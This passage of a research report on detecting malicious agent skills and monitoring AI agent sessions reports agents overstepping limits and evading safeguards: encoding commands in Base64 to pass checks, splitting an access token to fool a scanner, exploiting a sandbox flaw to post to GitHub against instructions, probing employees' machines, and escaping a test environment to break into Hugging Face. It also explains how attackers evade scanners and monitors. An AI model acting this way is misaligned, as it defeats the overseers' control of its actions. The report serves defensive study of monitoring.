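SkillDetonate did far better than the Cisco scanner on the benchmark, but the scanner caught more of the real-world skills in their original form. After Ji and colleagues rewrote those skills without changing their behaviour, the scanner's detection rate fell to 10.1%, while SkillDetonate's was 83.8%. Averaged over original and rewritten versions, SkillDetonate caught 96.7% of the benchmark attacks and 87.3% of the real-world ones, and flagged 2% of harmless skills.

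The markers mainly prevent false alarms. Without them, SkillDetonate had to treat access to a sensitive file or a network connection as suspicious in itself. It still caught 95.8% of the benchmark attacks, but it flagged 16% of the harmless skills. Detection depended more on passing newly written instructions to the agent, and fell to 74.7% without that step.

### How fair the comparison was

Ji and colleagues designed both SkillDetonate, the winning detector, and the rewriting. They tuned some of the rewriting against the Cisco scanner, the only outside scanner in this comparison, and nobody made a similar effort to defeat SkillDetonate. With a rewriting method from other researchers, the Cisco scanner caught 84.7% of the benchmark attacks and SkillDetonate caught 89.3%. The Cisco scanner's fall to 10% is good evidence of what a determined attacker can do to a scanner whose rules are public.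 It is much weaker evidence of how the scanner performs against attackers who make no such effort, and the unaltered real-world skills suggest that many attackers don't.

The false-positive rate is also uncertain. The test had only 50 distinct harmless skills, each in three versions, and SkillDetonate flagged one of the 50 originals, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%. The harmless skills also seem to have been easy to recognize as harmless. The Cisco scanner flagged 2% of them, whereas Guo and colleagues found that it flagged 9.6% of popular skills with patterns alone and 36.6% with a language model. Popular skills routinely connect to web services with the user's key, which would be a harder test for SkillDetonate.

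Both test sets also favoured a detector that watches the operating system. Ji and colleagues left social-engineering attacks out of the benchmark. They also removed 81 of the 703 real-world skills because they could not reproduce and observe the harm in a single Linux sandbox. Removing skills that the sandbox cannot trigger should raise the detection rate, so it is hard to accept their description of that rate as a lower bound. If SkillDetonate had missed all 81, it would have caught about 78% of the full set of unaltered skills.

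*Honderden nepmodules voor Claude Code installeren wachtwoordsteler op Windows*, an article on the Dutch technology site ID.nl, describes copies of popular Claude Code skills that did most of what users expected but also installed a password stealer on Windows. One was still in a public directory after three automated security services had cleared it. A Linux sandbox could not have run the Windows program, so SkillDetonate might have missed it too.

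Other attacks have no effect that the two rules cover. A skill can instruct an agent to slant its answers or adopt a different goal, and Guo and colleagues had to use a language model to confirm such attacks because system calls did not reveal them. MELON also has difficulty with attacks that work through the agent's written reply. Heavy processor use, one of Hu and colleagues' 13 harms, would be obvious on a running machine, but SkillDetonate has no rule for it.

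### What happens outside the sandbox run

A sandbox can detect only what a skill does while running inside it. In most of the real-world attacks that SkillDetonate missed, Ji and colleagues found that the agent had read the malicious instruction but not carried it out. The agent was right not to, but the skill was still dangerous because a user's agent might run on a model more likely to comply. In other cases, the attacker's server was offline or the skill needed an account that the sandbox lacked, and a few runs reached the 900-second time limit. Ji and colleagues also expect some skills to check for a sandbox and do nothing harmful inside it, as some malware does.

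A malicious skill can also go undetected in a sandbox run by delaying its harm until a later session. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) describes a search of 98,380 skills that used static analysis to find candidates and sandbox runs to test them, and confirmed 157 as malicious. The researchers then examined a sample of 413 candidates that had done nothing harmful in the sandbox. About eight of these were malicious, and had stored something in one session to run in a later one. At that rate, the search would have missed about 78 malicious skills among all the unconfirmed candidates, half as many as it confirmed.

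Some independent evidence suggests that a sandbox record helps despite these gaps. In *The Devil Wears Markdown*, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) gave the same group of language models different evidence about 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills.

| Evidence given to the models | Malicious skills caught (of 80) | Harmless skills flagged (of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| The skill's files | 54 | 21 |
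| Files and pattern matches | 28 | 3 |
| Files and sandbox record | 63 | 5 |
| All three | 68 | 5 |

The sandbox record raised recall and removed most of the false alarms, whereas with pattern matches alone the models labeled far too few skills malicious. This is a cleaner comparison than SkillDetonate against Cisco, because only the evidence changed. But Claude Opus 4.8 operated the sandbox, with instructions to skip any dangerous step and write down what it skipped and why. The record therefore included a strong model's account of the skill's instructions as well as the skill's effects, while smaller open models gave the verdicts. Some of the improvement may have come from Opus's better reading of the instructions. Truong-Le and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt to the system, and they warn that one uneventful sandbox run cannot establish that a skill is harmless.

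### The cost of running every skill

SkillDetonate took about seven times as long per skill as the Cisco scanner and used 14,100 tokens, compared with 5,600. The speed gap is much wider with scanners that only match patterns. *SkillsMetric* (2026) reports that its own static analysis processes more than 100 skills a second, and that review by a language model processes about one. At those speeds, pattern matching could cover SkillsMP's 1.6 million skills in under five hours and a language model could cover them in about 19 days. SkillDetonate would need almost eight years on one machine, or about three days on a thousand.

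New submissions are more manageable. Guo and colleagues cite over 500 a day on major platforms, and one machine could run 500 skills through SkillDetonate in about 21 hours. Ji and colleagues consider the overhead acceptable because a marketplace would run each skill only once. But TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes attackers who published copies of existing skills and later added code to steal credentials, so a marketplace would have to repeat the run after every update.

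## How many alerts are false, and do detectors work on new tools and tasks?

SkillDetonate wrongly flagged 2% of harmless skills, but the share of false alerts in a marketplace also depends on how many of its skills are malicious. If 10 of every 1,000 skills were malicious, a detector with SkillDetonate's average rates on real-world attacks would catch about 9 of them and flag about 20 harmless ones, so roughly two thirds of the alerts would be false. If half of the skills were malicious, almost every alert would be correct. The same applies to monitors of agent sessions, but the problem is hard to see in most published tests because attacks make up a large part of their data.

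### From a false-positive rate to a share of false alerts

Take N sessions, with a share p of them hijacked. The detector flags p·N·TPR of the hijacked sessions, where TPR is the true-positive rate, or recall. It also flags (1 − p)·N·FPR of the harmless ones, where FPR is the false-positive rate. Precision is the first number divided by the sum of the two, and N cancels out:

precision = p·TPR / (p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR)

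One detector that Abbasi and colleagues tested has a recall of 0.771 and a false-positive rate of 0.192. If 20 of 1,000 sessions are hijacked, it produces

- true alerts: 20 × 0.771 ≈ 15
- false alerts: 980 × 0.192 ≈ 188
- precision: 15.4 / 203.6 ≈ 0.076

An analyst would have to open about thirteen flagged sessions to find one hijack. On a test set that is half attacks, the same detector at the same threshold would have a precision of 0.80.

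The ratio of true to false alerts makes the cause easier to see:

true alerts / false alerts = p/(1 − p) × TPR/FPR

If 2% of sessions are hijacked, the odds that any given session is hijacked are 1 to 49. An alert multiplies those odds by the ratio of the detector's recall to its false-positive rate, which is about 4 here, so there are about twelve false alerts for each true one. Catching every hijack would raise precision only to 0.096, while halving the false-positive rate would raise it to 0.14. For half the alerts to be true at this recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 1.6%.

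Axelsson made this argument about computer networks in 2000, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. The fallacy is to judge a positive result by the accuracy of the test and ignore how rare the condition is. His first example is a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of having it.

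He then imagined a small network that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, precision would be 66% for a detector that caught every intrusion and 58% for one that caught 70% of them. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, precision would be about 2% at best. Axelsson assumed that a security officer would tolerate a detector only if no more than half its alarms were false. He thought even this limit was generous, because studies in power stations and paper mills suggested that most operators would have stopped trusting the alarm by then, though nobody had run such a study on intrusion detection.

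Axelsson also compared published test results with his target false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000. Anomaly detectors, which flag whatever is unusual, had rates at least ten times too high. The best signature detector came close to the target, but the signature systems' detection rates fell sharply on new attacks.

Sommer and Paxson described a further difficulty for anomaly detectors in *Outside the Closed World* (2010). Abbasi and colleagues summarise it as a mismatch between most machine learning, which assumes a closed world, and anomaly-based intrusion detection, which does not fit that assumption. In a closed world, the cases a detector is used on resemble its training data. A company's agents keep getting new tools and new kinds of request, which are unusual at first but mostly harmless.

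### Eleven evaluations and two benchmarks

Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of detectors that judge agent traces. They found the evaluations through targeted searches up to September 2026, do not call the audit a systematic review, and may have missed some work. In the test sets that mixed attacks with harmless traces, attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the samples. At 86%, a program that flagged every trace would have a precision of 0.86. None of the evaluations varied the share of attacks, only four reported a measure that doesn't depend on a threshold, and six included no test on data from a second benchmark or source.

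They ran their own tests on two benchmarks. AgentDrift contains 12,536 synthetic traces written by a Llama 3.3 model, covering email, banking, web, coding and medical work. Of these, 5,536 are hijacks, 1,500 are failed attacks, 4,000 are ordinary harmless traces and 1,500 are harmless traces that are difficult to tell from attacks ("hard negatives"). Each of the five domains has its own tools, 103 in all. They also used AgentDojo's recorded runs of five models with no defence in place. After they removed runs with fewer than two tool calls, 2,294 hijacked and 392 harmless traces remained, plus 4,987 failed attacks that they scored separately.

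They trained five detectors:

- The behaviour model reads ten features of a trace, such as the number of calls, the length of the results, and the share of tools with names like "send" or "delete". It is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the sum into a probability.
- The combined model adds counts of how often the agent called each tool.
- The sequence model is a small neural network that reads the tool names in order, along with the ten features.
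- The step-embedding model is a reimplementation of DriftNet, and reads each call with its arguments and result.
- The word model is a logistic regression on all the words in the trace, including any planted instruction.

The tests also included AlignmentCheck, which uses a language model to judge whether each action serves the user's request. It needed no training on either benchmark. It ran once with Llama 3.3 70B as the judge and once with Claude Sonnet 5.5.

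Before testing, the researchers fixed each trained detector's threshold at the level that caught 80% of the attacks in its training data. Choosing the threshold on test data would make a detector look better than it would be in use, because a security team doesn't have labels for future sessions. For AlignmentCheck, they used Meta's released rule, which flags a trace if the model flags any step in it.

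### Alerts when 2% of sessions are hijacked

The table gives results on AgentDrift, with test traces that come from the same mix of domains and tools as the training traces. The last two columns use the precision formula with a prevalence of 2%.

| Detector | AUROC | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision | Alerts per 1,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour model | 0.830 | 79.5% | 28.4% | 0.054 | 294 |
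| Combined model | 0.879 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 0.076 | 203 |
| Sequence model | 0.936 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 0.238 | 58 |
| Word model | 0.999 | 76.3% | 0% | 1.000 | 15 |
| AlignmentCheck, Llama | 0.856 | 84.7% | 22.1% | 0.073 | 233 |
| AlignmentCheck, Claude | 0.817 | 87.4% | 31.3% | 0.054 | 324 |

An AUROC of 0.879 sounds respectable, but more than nine in ten of the combined model's alerts would be false. The sequence model does much better at the price of missing almost a third of the hijacks. The word model raised no false alarms on 825 harmless traces, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.4% and a precision as low as 0.77. (It owes this result to the way AgentDrift's traces were written, and the skill does not carry over to other data.)

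Precision also depends on what the harmless sessions are like. The combined model flagged 11.8% of the ordinary harmless traces but 38.7% of the hard negatives. At the same prevalence of 2%, its precision would be 0.117 if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 0.039 if they were all hard negatives. A developer could raise the published precision from 0.076 to 0.117 by leaving out the hard negatives, without changing the detector. Agents that often forward documents or pay new suppliers probably produce more hard negatives than agents that only answer questions.

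### When half the tools are new

A monitor will encounter tools that did not exist when it was trained. Abbasi and colleagues measured this with tool coverage, the share of calls in a test set whose tool also appeared in training. They lowered coverage in steps by hiding randomly selected tool names from the detectors, and left the traces otherwise unchanged. Each cell gives the AUROC.

| Tool coverage | Behaviour model | Combined model | Sequence model |
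|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.830 | 0.879 | 0.936 |
| 48% | 0.830 | 0.825 | between the two ends |
| 0% | 0.830 | 0.787 | 0.674 |

The sequence model ranks traces best and the behaviour model worst when every tool is familiar, but the order reverses when none are. The rankings cross somewhere between 78% and 48% coverage, so if a company chose a detector for its test score and later replaced about half its agents' tools, that detector could become the worst of the three. The sequence model's false alarms also rose, from 4.5% of harmless traces when it had all the tool names to 73.7% when it had none.

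The combined model represents tools by a list of counts, one for each tool it knows. If a trace contains only new tools, every count is zero, a pattern that never occurred in training. The model still rescales those zeros and multiplies them by its learned weights. In tests with one domain left out of training, this added a constant of 1.65 to 1.90 to the score of every trace, enough to multiply the estimated odds of an attack by five to seven. The constant pushes many harmless traces over the threshold, but it can't affect the ranking because every trace receives it. The ranking is worse because the weights on the other ten features were tuned to work alongside the tool counts, and without those counts they rank traces less accurately than the behaviour model's weights do.

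The sequence model replaces each unfamiliar tool with a token that means "unknown". No training trace contained that token, so the model never learned how to handle it. To fix this, the researchers replaced each tool name with "unknown" 20% of the time during training, a form of dropout. The retrained model had a slightly higher AUROC than the original when all tools were familiar, 0.943, and reached 0.794 when none were. Its false-positive rate stayed between 5% and 7% throughout.

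Dropout does not solve the problem of thresholds. The step-embedding model has no untrained inputs, because it can turn any tool name into a vector, and it still ranked traces well in a domain left out of training, with AUROCs of 0.904 to 0.959. But its fixed threshold no longer suited the scores. False alarms rose from 0.1% to 10.6% in the web domain, and recall fell to 34.5% in banking. A team could adjust the threshold on its own unlabelled sessions until the number of alerts looked right, but this controls only the workload. With that adjustment, the sequence model found 12% to 27% of hijacks in the unfamiliar domains at a prevalence of 2%.

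New tasks were much less of a problem than new tools. AUROC did not clearly change when the test traces came from unfamiliar tasks that used familiar tools. The reversal may arise partly because no two domains in AgentDrift share a tool. In a similar test on recorded AgentDojo runs, which left out one group of tasks and tools at a time, the combined model did not consistently fall below the behaviour model.

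A detector that does not use the words of an attack can still depend on something the attacker controls. The behaviour model gave the most weight to the average length of tool results, which tended to be short in AgentDrift's attacked traces. An attacker could lengthen them by planting more text. When the researchers added 1,200 characters to the planted text, recall fell from 77.1% to 3.3% for the combined model, from 68.2% to zero for the sequence model, and from 79.6% to 53.1% for the step-embedding model. They did not test whether an agent would still obey the longer text.

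### Trained on one benchmark, tested on another

After training on AgentDrift, none of the five detectors separated hijacked from harmless AgentDojo traces better than chance, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52. The combined model flagged 22.5% of the hijacked traces and 22.4% of the harmless ones, so its alerts did not help tell them apart. When Abbasi and colleagues trained the same designs on AgentDojo and tested them on different user tasks from that benchmark, the AUROCs were 0.74 to 0.996, so AgentDojo's hijacks are not unusually hard to detect.

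The word model's AUROC fell from 0.999 on AgentDrift to 0.520 on AgentDojo. AgentDrift's generator used a different template for each category of trace, and the word model learned the templates. The token "2026", for example, appeared in 74% of the ordinary harmless training traces and 85% of the failed attacks, but in under 5% of the hijacks and none of the hard negatives. Removing all digits made almost no difference, because many other words also revealed the template.

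In AgentDojo, the five fixed strings nearly separate hijacked traces from harmless ones because the harmless runs contain no planted text. If failed attacks also count as negatives, the published counts imply that a rule searching for the strings would wrongly flag 88% of the sessions that were not hijacked, and its AUROC would fall from 0.998 to about 0.56. AlignmentCheck's AUROC on that larger set was 0.916 with Llama and 0.918 with Claude. A detector trained on AgentDojo with an AUROC of 0.99 may have learned only the five strings, and a test that leaves out failed attacks can't show whether it learned anything more. *Agent-Sentry* partly addresses this problem by testing three formats for the planted instructions.

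AlignmentCheck's results on the smaller set, without the failed attacks, were also strong. Its AUROC was 0.930 with Llama and 0.934 with Claude. The judging model mattered more once the monitor had to decide which traces to flag:

| AlignmentCheck on AgentDojo | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.0% | 17.3% | 0.096 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 88.3% | 3.8% | 0.320 |

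The two versions rank traces about equally well and catch nearly the same share of hijacks, but the Claude version raises less than a quarter as many false alarms. Its precision is uncertain because there were only 392 harmless traces, and the reported range is 0.203 to 0.591. Claude also declined to judge 174 steps, and the released rule counts a missing answer as an alert. Without those refusals, the false-positive rate would be 2.8%. On AgentDrift, however, Claude flagged 31.3% of harmless traces, more than Llama did, so it is not consistently the better judge.

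A monitor with a precision of 0.096 can still be useful for audits. In an audit of 1,000 sessions containing 20 hijacks, the analyst would read about 188 sessions and find 18 of the 20 hijacks, which is far less work for a team that would otherwise read everything. The same precision would be much harder to accept in a monitor that can block actions, since it would interrupt about one harmless session in six.

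AlignmentCheck may transfer because it reads neither the text of tool results nor their length, so it can't learn a benchmark's phrases or templates from them. Abbasi and colleagues consider this plausible but unproven. Meta had already evaluated AlignmentCheck's prompt on AgentDojo and may have refined it with that benchmark in mind. AlignmentCheck also relies partly on tool names. When the researchers hid them all on AgentDrift, the Llama version's AUROC fell from 0.856 to 0.765.

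The trained detectors' failure to transfer is also hard to attribute to a single cause, because the two benchmarks differ in their tools, their attacks, the models that produced the traces and the definition of a hijack. The study tested transfer in only one direction, and about 81% of the hijacked AgentDojo traces came from a single May 2024 version of GPT-4o. Only the plan for AlignmentCheck was on record before its results were known, and the study included no adaptive attacker. Detectors trained on several varied sources might do better, but the study gives no evidence either way.

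### Longer traces

Programming agents can work for hours, and Martin and Roger note in *Classifier Context Rot* that the resulting transcripts often exceed 500,000 tokens, while earlier monitoring benchmarks rarely went beyond 100,000. They added 800,000 tokens of harmless programming work to the start of sessions in which an agent maliciously disabled a firewall. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, acting as monitors, missed the dangerous action 2 to 30 times as often as in the original sessions.

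The monitors did worst when the attack was in the middle. With 500,000 harmless tokens before it and 100,000 after, detection by a model without extended reasoning fell to 5%. Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning did much better. Length also reduced detection of obvious attacks, such as a single command that uploaded the user's data to an outside address.

Martin and Roger tried two remedies that need no retraining. One is to run the monitor repeatedly during the session, so that it reads each action while the action is still recent. This helped, but every extra run costs money and adds another chance of a false alarm. The other is to follow each tool call with a reminder to look for malicious actions. Reminders improved detection of the obvious attacks but not of the subtler firewall attacks. *Classifier Context Rot* compares transcript lengths more reliably than it compares models, because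 the researchers adjusted each monitor to flag fewer than 2% of clean transcripts but did not measure that rate precisely.

Long traces can also make harmless behaviour look suspicious. Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Paranoid Monitors*, studied an agent that reads a user's email to find out how much she owes her friends and then pays them. They padded the traces with extra searches and planted four kinds of violation. In one, the agent paid an address that differed from the right one by a single letter. In another, it split a forbidden transfer of $9,500 into three payments of $3,100. The monitor gave each trace a suspicion score from 1 to 5, and the researchers measured

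gap = average score of malicious traces − average score of harmless traces

For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gap was close to zero in traces of more than 50,000 tokens. In traces of more than 30,000 tokens, standard monitors sometimes gave harmless traces higher scores than malicious ones. When that happens, any threshold that flags the malicious traces also flags the harmless ones that scored higher.

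Yang and colleagues then had one model extract a short ledger of relevant facts, such as which addresses the user had approved, and a second model judge only that ledger. The gap rose above 1.5 for most kinds of violation, even in the longest traces. But the researchers told the first model what sort of fact to look for, using a separate extraction prompt for each kind of violation. In real use, nobody would know in advance which violation to expect, so the gain would probably be smaller.

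Some models also refused to do the job. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to assess any of the split-payment traces shorter than 40,000 tokens, apparently because it mistook the task for a request to help with money laundering. A developer has to decide in advance how to treat a refusal. Counting it as an alert, as AlignmentCheck does, produces more false alarms, while counting it as a pass can let an attack through.

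Tests on short sessions are a poor guide to which monitors will work on long ones. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) reports results for seven monitors on sessions of 2 to 64 turns. Two of the monitors were almost perfect on short sessions but barely better than chance on long ones, and nothing in their short-session results predicted the drop. Developers therefore have to test a monitor on traces as long as those it will be used on.

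### How common are hijacked sessions?

All these precision figures depend on a prevalence that nobody has measured well. Abbasi and colleagues used values from 1% to 10%, and the size of their test sets determined the lower end. The real prevalence for a given agent is roughly the share of sessions in which it meets a planted instruction, multiplied by the chance that it obeys. Both differ a lot between agents. For example, an attacker can reach a mail assistant that reads messages from strangers much more easily than a programming agent confined to one company's code.

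The best public evidence on the first factor is Google's scan of the web, published in April 2026, but it doesn't give a rate. Google reports only the 32% rise over three months, not the number of malicious pages it found among the two to three billion in each snapshot. The archive leaves out private email, most social media, and any site that blocks crawlers or requires a login. Even a complete count of pages would not give the share of sessions, because agents don't visit pages at random. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes a report from the security company Forcepoint, published the same week, that also documented real attacks of this kind. The two reports show that such attacks exist outside the laboratory, but not how often agents obey them.

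The uncertainty matters because the range is so wide. The next table uses AlignmentCheck's recall and false-positive rates on AgentDojo and varies only the prevalence.

| Share of sessions hijacked | False alerts per true alert, Llama | False alerts per true alert, Claude |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| 2% | 9.4 | 2.1 |
| 0.1% | 190 | 43 |
| 0.01% | 1,900 | 430 |

If one session in a thousand contained a planted instruction and the agent obeyed one in ten of those, prevalence would be 0.01%, as in the last row. These inputs are illustrative, but they are not extreme for an agent that mostly reads trusted material. At that prevalence, even the better version would flag hundreds of harmless sessions for an analyst to review for each real hijack.

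Google expects attacks to grow in scale and sophistication. More frequent attacks would raise precision even if the detectors stayed the same, though more sophisticated ones might lower recall. Axelsson thought intrusions on computer networks would have to become far more common, perhaps 30% or more of all activity, to change his calculation, and that an installation under that much attack would have worse problems than false alarms.

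## What has monitoring of agents in real use found?

Companies that run many agents can see the real mix of ordinary traffic, which no benchmark supplies, but they don't know how many of those sessions are harmful. They can check which of their alerts were right, but to estimate recall they have to plant attacks or compare their alerts with incidents discovered another way. Almost all the published figures also come from companies describing their own monitors.

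### OpenAI's internal coding agents

OpenAI's staff use agents to write and run code. *How we monitor internal coding agents for misalignment* (March 2026) describes a monitor, then the language model GPT-5.4 Thinking, that checks these sessions for behaviour at odds with what the user wanted. It receives everything the agent read, every tool call, and the agent's reasoning, which is the text a model writes for itself before it replies or acts. The monitor reviews sessions afterwards, so it doesn't delay the agent. It grades suspicious sessions by severity, and OpenAI sends the more serious ones to human reviewers within 30 minutes.

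The monitor covered tens of millions of traces over five months. It raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none at the highest level. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) put the share of traces that OpenAI escalated for review at 0.001% to 0.01%.

Some agents encoded commands in Base64 to get past a check, called other copies of the model to avoid a restriction, or tried to upload files to the public internet. In one session, an agent that had received hundreds of messages asking for the time began writing prompt injections aimed at its user, including a request to delete the user's access keys. OpenAI attributed this to extreme confusion. It found no sabotage or scheming, and mostly saw agents that were too eager to finish the task.

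According to OpenAI figures cited in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), less than 0.1% of internal coding traffic went unmonitored. That share could still be at least ten times larger than the share of traces that produced a moderate alert. Most of the unmonitored traffic came from custom or local setups, so it may not resemble the monitored traffic. An agent might also create such a gap itself. Pistillo and colleagues cite an October 2026 disclosure by OpenAI that its agents had launched deployments with monitoring switched off. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests that outside evaluators test whether agents can make their own traffic bypass the monitor.

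### How much a low alert count proves

OpenAI also found that the monitor had flagged every trace its employees had reported independently. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, objects that this means little if employees catch only obvious misbehaviour. A monitor could flag everything they report and still miss all the subtle cases. An engineer will notice when an agent deletes a branch of the code, but perhaps not when it slightly weakens a safety test.

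Anthropic tests its monitors with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts researchers construct to include the kind of harmful action a misaligned agent might take. It publishes how often the monitors flag these, but GovAI points out that later filters can discard a flagged transcript before any person reads it. Other models do this filtering and also summarise the flags. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, one or two in every thousand, and that people review about 50 of them.

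The chance that a person recognises an attack is therefore a product of four rates:

P = c × m × s × h

where c is the share of traffic the monitor covers, m the share of attacks it flags, s the share of those that survive the filters, and h the share that a reviewer recognises as serious. With c = 0.999, m = 0.9, s = 0.5 and h = 0.9, P is about 0.40, although the monitor itself catches nine attacks in ten. The last two values are invented, because nobody has published real ones. Anthropic acknowledges that it did not test the summarising and human review steps extensively.

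GovAI asks companies to publish four figures that would fill most of this gap:

- the fraction of model outputs that they monitor, for each type of deployment
- the fraction of synthetic attacks that reach human review
- the fraction of those that reviewers then escalate
- the time between an attack and its detection

It adds that the second and third figures mean little unless the synthetic attacks resemble real ones. Making them realistic may be the hardest part, because researchers have few confirmed cases of sabotage to imitate. Tests on past cases have a similar limit. Anthropic's monitor for training runs reliably detected about 90% of known reward hacks, in which a model earns credit without doing the task as intended, but that figure leaves out any hacks that nobody has noticed.

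### What Snowflake's flagged sessions turned out to be

Snowflake, a data storage and analysis company, has published a review of alerts from its own detector, which it plans to offer to customers. The detector looks for people who use agents for cyberattacks or other unauthorised activity. One model selects suspicious sessions and a separate stage judges them. Reviewers then checked 610 flagged sessions against the original requests, the agents' actions, the evidence of authorisation and the outcomes.

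| Result of the review | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed detection | 21 | 3.4% |
| Candidate detection | 2 | 0.3% |
| More context needed | 26 | 4.3% |
| Authorised engineering or security work | 561 | 92.0% |

Precision was therefore between 3.4% and 8.0%, depending on how the unresolved cases turn out. The precision formula gives values in this range for an ordinary detector when harmful sessions are rare. Snowflake warns against treating these figures as accuracy in production, because the detector selected the sessions and the reviewers applied a conservative standard. Recall can't be calculated from the review because it did not include sessions that the detector had not flagged.

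Most false alarms came from legitimate work that uses the same steps as an attack, such as checking permissions, reviewing security or troubleshooting a system. The model's confidence poorly predicted which alerts were real. In some confirmed cases, an agent had gone beyond the request, although the detector was designed to catch misuse by people.

In a second account from Snowflake, the detector also had information about people's roles and permissions. A three-week trial covered about 6,000 sessions from staff whose job is to test the company's systems by attacking them. The detector found risky activity by every participant, but raised no alerts once it took their authorisation into account. This avoids many useless alerts, but would presumably also make it harder to catch a team member who abused the permission.

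In a separate trial with about 12,000 traces from ordinary engineers, the detector flagged three people. Two were doing software development that looked like network scanning. In the third case, an agent had terminated a process for every user of a shared cloud workspace. Three other models also reviewed every trace, and people examined the disagreements. This could reveal some of the detector's misses, unless all the models missed the same things. In regular internal use, Snowflake processes about 18,000 traces a day and flags less than 0.2% of them. That is fewer than about 36 a day, which a small team could read.

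### Blocking an action before it runs

A review of finished sessions can find that an agent terminated a shared process, but can't prevent it. Claude Code's auto mode judges actions before they run. Anthropic introduced it because people had stopped paying attention to permission prompts and approved 93% of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* puts the rejection rate at 3% and reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off, so those users would have no check without an automatic one.

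Many actions skip the check. Claude Code allows file reads and searches because they change nothing, and edits inside the project folder because the user can reverse them. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the folder go to the classifier, a language model that works in two stages. The first stage answers only yes or no, and Anthropic tells it to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the second stage reads the same input again and reasons about it before deciding. Anthropic measured both stages on three sets of actions:

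| | Harmless real tool calls blocked (10,000) | Real overeager actions missed (52) | Synthetic data theft missed (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but more than doubles the misses. The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 real overeager actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%.

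In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised by the user. For example, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the agent tried to overwrite the project's history. The request was related to that action but didn't authorise it. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the instructions, but every fix did more harm than good.

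The same problem arises when an agent delegates work to a second agent. The second agent receives its task where a user's message would normally appear, so anything the first agent decided on its own looks authorised. Auto mode therefore checks the task when the first agent hands it over, and the second agent's actions before the results go back.

The 52 overeager actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. These are only the cases that somebody noticed, so GovAI's objection to OpenAI's comparison applies here too. Auto mode did much worse in a stress test with deliberately vague requests, which BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises. The test gave Claude Code 128 scenarios about deleting branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and removing old files, which resulted in 253 actions. Auto mode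 let through 115 of the 142 dangerous actions (81%) and blocked 22 of the 111 harmless ones (20%).

For the 160 actions that reached the classifier, the miss rate was 70.3%. If every block came from the classifier, it let through 64 dangerous actions, and the other 51 missed actions never reached it. Nearly half of the misses would then come from the rules that decide what to check, so a better classifier would not have caught them. A secondary summary is weak evidence, another Claude model labelled the actions with some human checking, and the requests were much more ambiguous than most real ones. Even so, the difference between 17% and 81% suggests that auto mode's miss rate depends heavily on how clearly users say what they want.

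As with Operator's screens, false alarms add up over a session. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per action, 100 independent checks would give a 33% chance of at least one needless refusal. The agent can usually find another way, so the user may not notice. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, a customer's team found a refusal in roughly 10% of its sessions, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the classifier works. But at that rate, harmless sessions with about 26 checked actions each would produce the same 10% from false alarms alone, so the figure doesn't show how many refusals were correct.

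### When every step looks acceptable

OpenAI found a different weakness in mid-2026, when it gave some staff access to a model built to work on its own for very long periods. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a session in which the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked the model after detecting an access token in its output. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and had its program join them later, so the complete token never appeared as one string.

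The scanner worked much like an input signature, except that it searched what the agent wrote. The agent defeated it by changing the text, acting as an adaptive attacker against its own safeguards with no outsider involved.

In another session, the model had instructions to post its results only to Slack. It instead followed a benchmark's public instructions and spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox to publish the results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up at this point.

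OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that follows the whole trace and judges what a sequence of actions is leading to. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. To test it, OpenAI replayed a few of the settings in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI rated all the ones they missed as low severity.

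OpenAI gives no catch rate, and the model did not always attempt the same thing again in the replays. Some of the misses also seem more serious than the label suggests. In one, the model explored other machines on the company's network without a good reason and tried unsuccessfully to log in to other employees' machines. In another, it issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill on a machine, and did no harm only because the command timed out.

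### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had planted an instruction telling them to. OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can exploit software flaws, and some of the tasks were probably impossible. The agents escaped from the test environment and, once they had internet access, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions and searched for them there.

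An input signature had nothing to match, because the user's request was an ordinary evaluation task and the tool results contained no known attack. The agents also read messages they had left for one another in Artifactory, a software package store they had turned into a message board. OpenAI lists these messages among the causes. But in a typical early message, an agent asked others to upload a missing file, and no list of injection phrases would include that request.

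The effects on OpenAI's own systems were much easier to detect. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 describes a series of warnings:

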